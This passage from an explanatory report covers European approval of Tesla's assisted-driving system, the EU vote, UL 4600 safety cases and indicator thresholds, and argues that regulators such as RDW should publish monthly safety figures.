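After the approval, RDW increased Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month. In its June explanation, RDW wrote that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. If the term means crashes that set off an airbag, European Teslas driven manually on highways would have had about 1.7 over the same distance, with a 17% chance of having none. The Dutch record was encouraging by June but could not yet show that the system was safer than manual driving. In November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026)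 reported that RDW had still not needed to act on any relevant incident.

### Where the European approval stands

Other member states can recognize the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* reports that Slovenia did no testing of its own. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, twelve countries had approved the system by December 2, including the Netherlands and, most recently, Italy. Because these approvals rest on the same assessment, they are not twelve independent findings that the system is safe.

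The EU as a whole had made no decision by December 5, 2026. Its technical committee on motor vehicles discussed the system further in October and meets again on December 15. For authorization, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must support it. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

Member states' main objections concerned speed and driver monitoring. Drivers could originally set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a reduction to 10%, or 55 km/h. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). This brings the system closer to meeting Regulation 171's ban on default margins.

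Tesla also renamed the European system Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened its attention warnings and required drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Germany had made the new name and the 10% limit conditions of its support. On December 4, France announced that it would also vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If both countries and the twelve that have already approved the system all vote yes, Tesla will have 14 votes, one short of the minimum.

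The Commission is preparing a draft decision, but Jakobi reports that everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are needed. None of the reported changes would require Tesla to reach a particular number of miles between interventions.

The vote on exempting one company's system could lead to a new rule for all manufacturers. If the EU authorizes the system, Article 40 requires the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains.

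### UL 4600 and safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. The developer must present a safety case, the kind of structured argument that California now also requires. The standard does not set a fixed number of test miles.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases, explain why these need structure. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. They also look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it.

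UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check the argument in a safety case against driving data. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably wrong, and the developer has to correct the product or the argument.

Suppose a company plans to remove its test drivers. Its safety case claims that the car makes a dangerous error in no more than one of every 10,000 right turns across a bicycle lane. The company uses the following indicator:

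takeovers to protect a cyclist ÷ right turns across a bicycle lane ≤ 1 in 10,000

If the claim is true, test drivers should take over at most four times on average in 40,000 turns. They take over nine times. If the true rate were at the threshold, the chance of nine or more takeovers would be about 2%, so the claim is probably false. No cyclist has been hurt, and the car's overall intervention rate might still look excellent because these turns are such a small part of its driving.

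Missing the threshold matters because other claims depend on it. Suppose the company also estimated that one in 50 of these errors would end in a collision without a test driver. It would have predicted at most one collision per 500,000 turns, but the observed rate of takeovers raises that to one per 222,000. The company has learned that its collision estimate is probably too low without waiting for a driverless car to crash.

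A low takeover count can also mislead. A car exactly at the threshold has a 61% chance of completing 5,000 turns without a takeover. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold would take about 30,000 turns with no takeovers, and even that would mean little if the test drivers weren't paying attention. The company would need a second indicator, such as how often the car passed within a meter of a cyclist, whether or not anyone took over. If managers had also told the drivers to avoid unnecessary takeovers, the car might still be safe, but a low count would be weaker evidence of it.

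### The UN's automated driving rules and China's standard

The UN has been developing a separate regulation for automated driving systems. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft for the UN's vehicle-regulation forum to consider in June. The draft requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system and present a safety case, which the authority audits alongside track and road tests. The manufacturer must also monitor and report on its cars after release. Data on takeovers by test drivers could support the safety case, but the draft does not make an intervention rate the measure of safety.

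China has concentrated on Level 2, which it calls combined driver assistance. Its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027. The draft requires systems to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and it includes track and road tests. Either set of rules may change before it is final. Tesla began releasing its assisted-driving software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026, according to Claims Journal.

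### Public figures or a whole safety case

The road safety group ETSC asked RDW, in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, to publish its evidence that the system contributes to road safety, particularly beyond the benefits of the crash-avoidance features that EU cars must already have. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports that contribution and that independent research has found no extra benefit from this kind of assistance.

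A few published statistics, collected under common definitions, would let researchers notice if an update made a system more dangerous. They would also let a country question another authority's judgment before adopting it. A safety case offers much less protection if only the company that wrote it and one regulator can read it. The company chooses how to frame the argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias, missing hazards and insufficient testing among the reasons to doubt a safety case.

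Supporters of safety cases can answer that no short list of figures could justify releasing a system. Deaths are too rare to measure before release, intervention rates depend on the supervisor, and crash rates depend on where people drive. California's disengagement reports showed how easily people turn a public number into a ranking that rewards the wrong behavior. A safety case can combine mileage with track tests, failure analysis and evidence about drivers, and it can cover dangerous situations that have never occurred on the road.

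However, there is no agreed method for combining this evidence into one level of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call this calculation "very much a research topic", and in many cases engineers simply judge that they have dealt with the important doubts. Two competent assessors could read the same case and reach different decisions.

The whole case is the better basis for approval, but that does not justify keeping all the numbers private. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. That is a good reason to withhold software details, but a weaker reason to withhold crash counts. Every month, RDW could publish each indicator's definition, threshold and result, along with the distance driven on each type of road. RDW says there have been no relevant incidents, but people outside the process cannot tell which incidents it would consider relevant.
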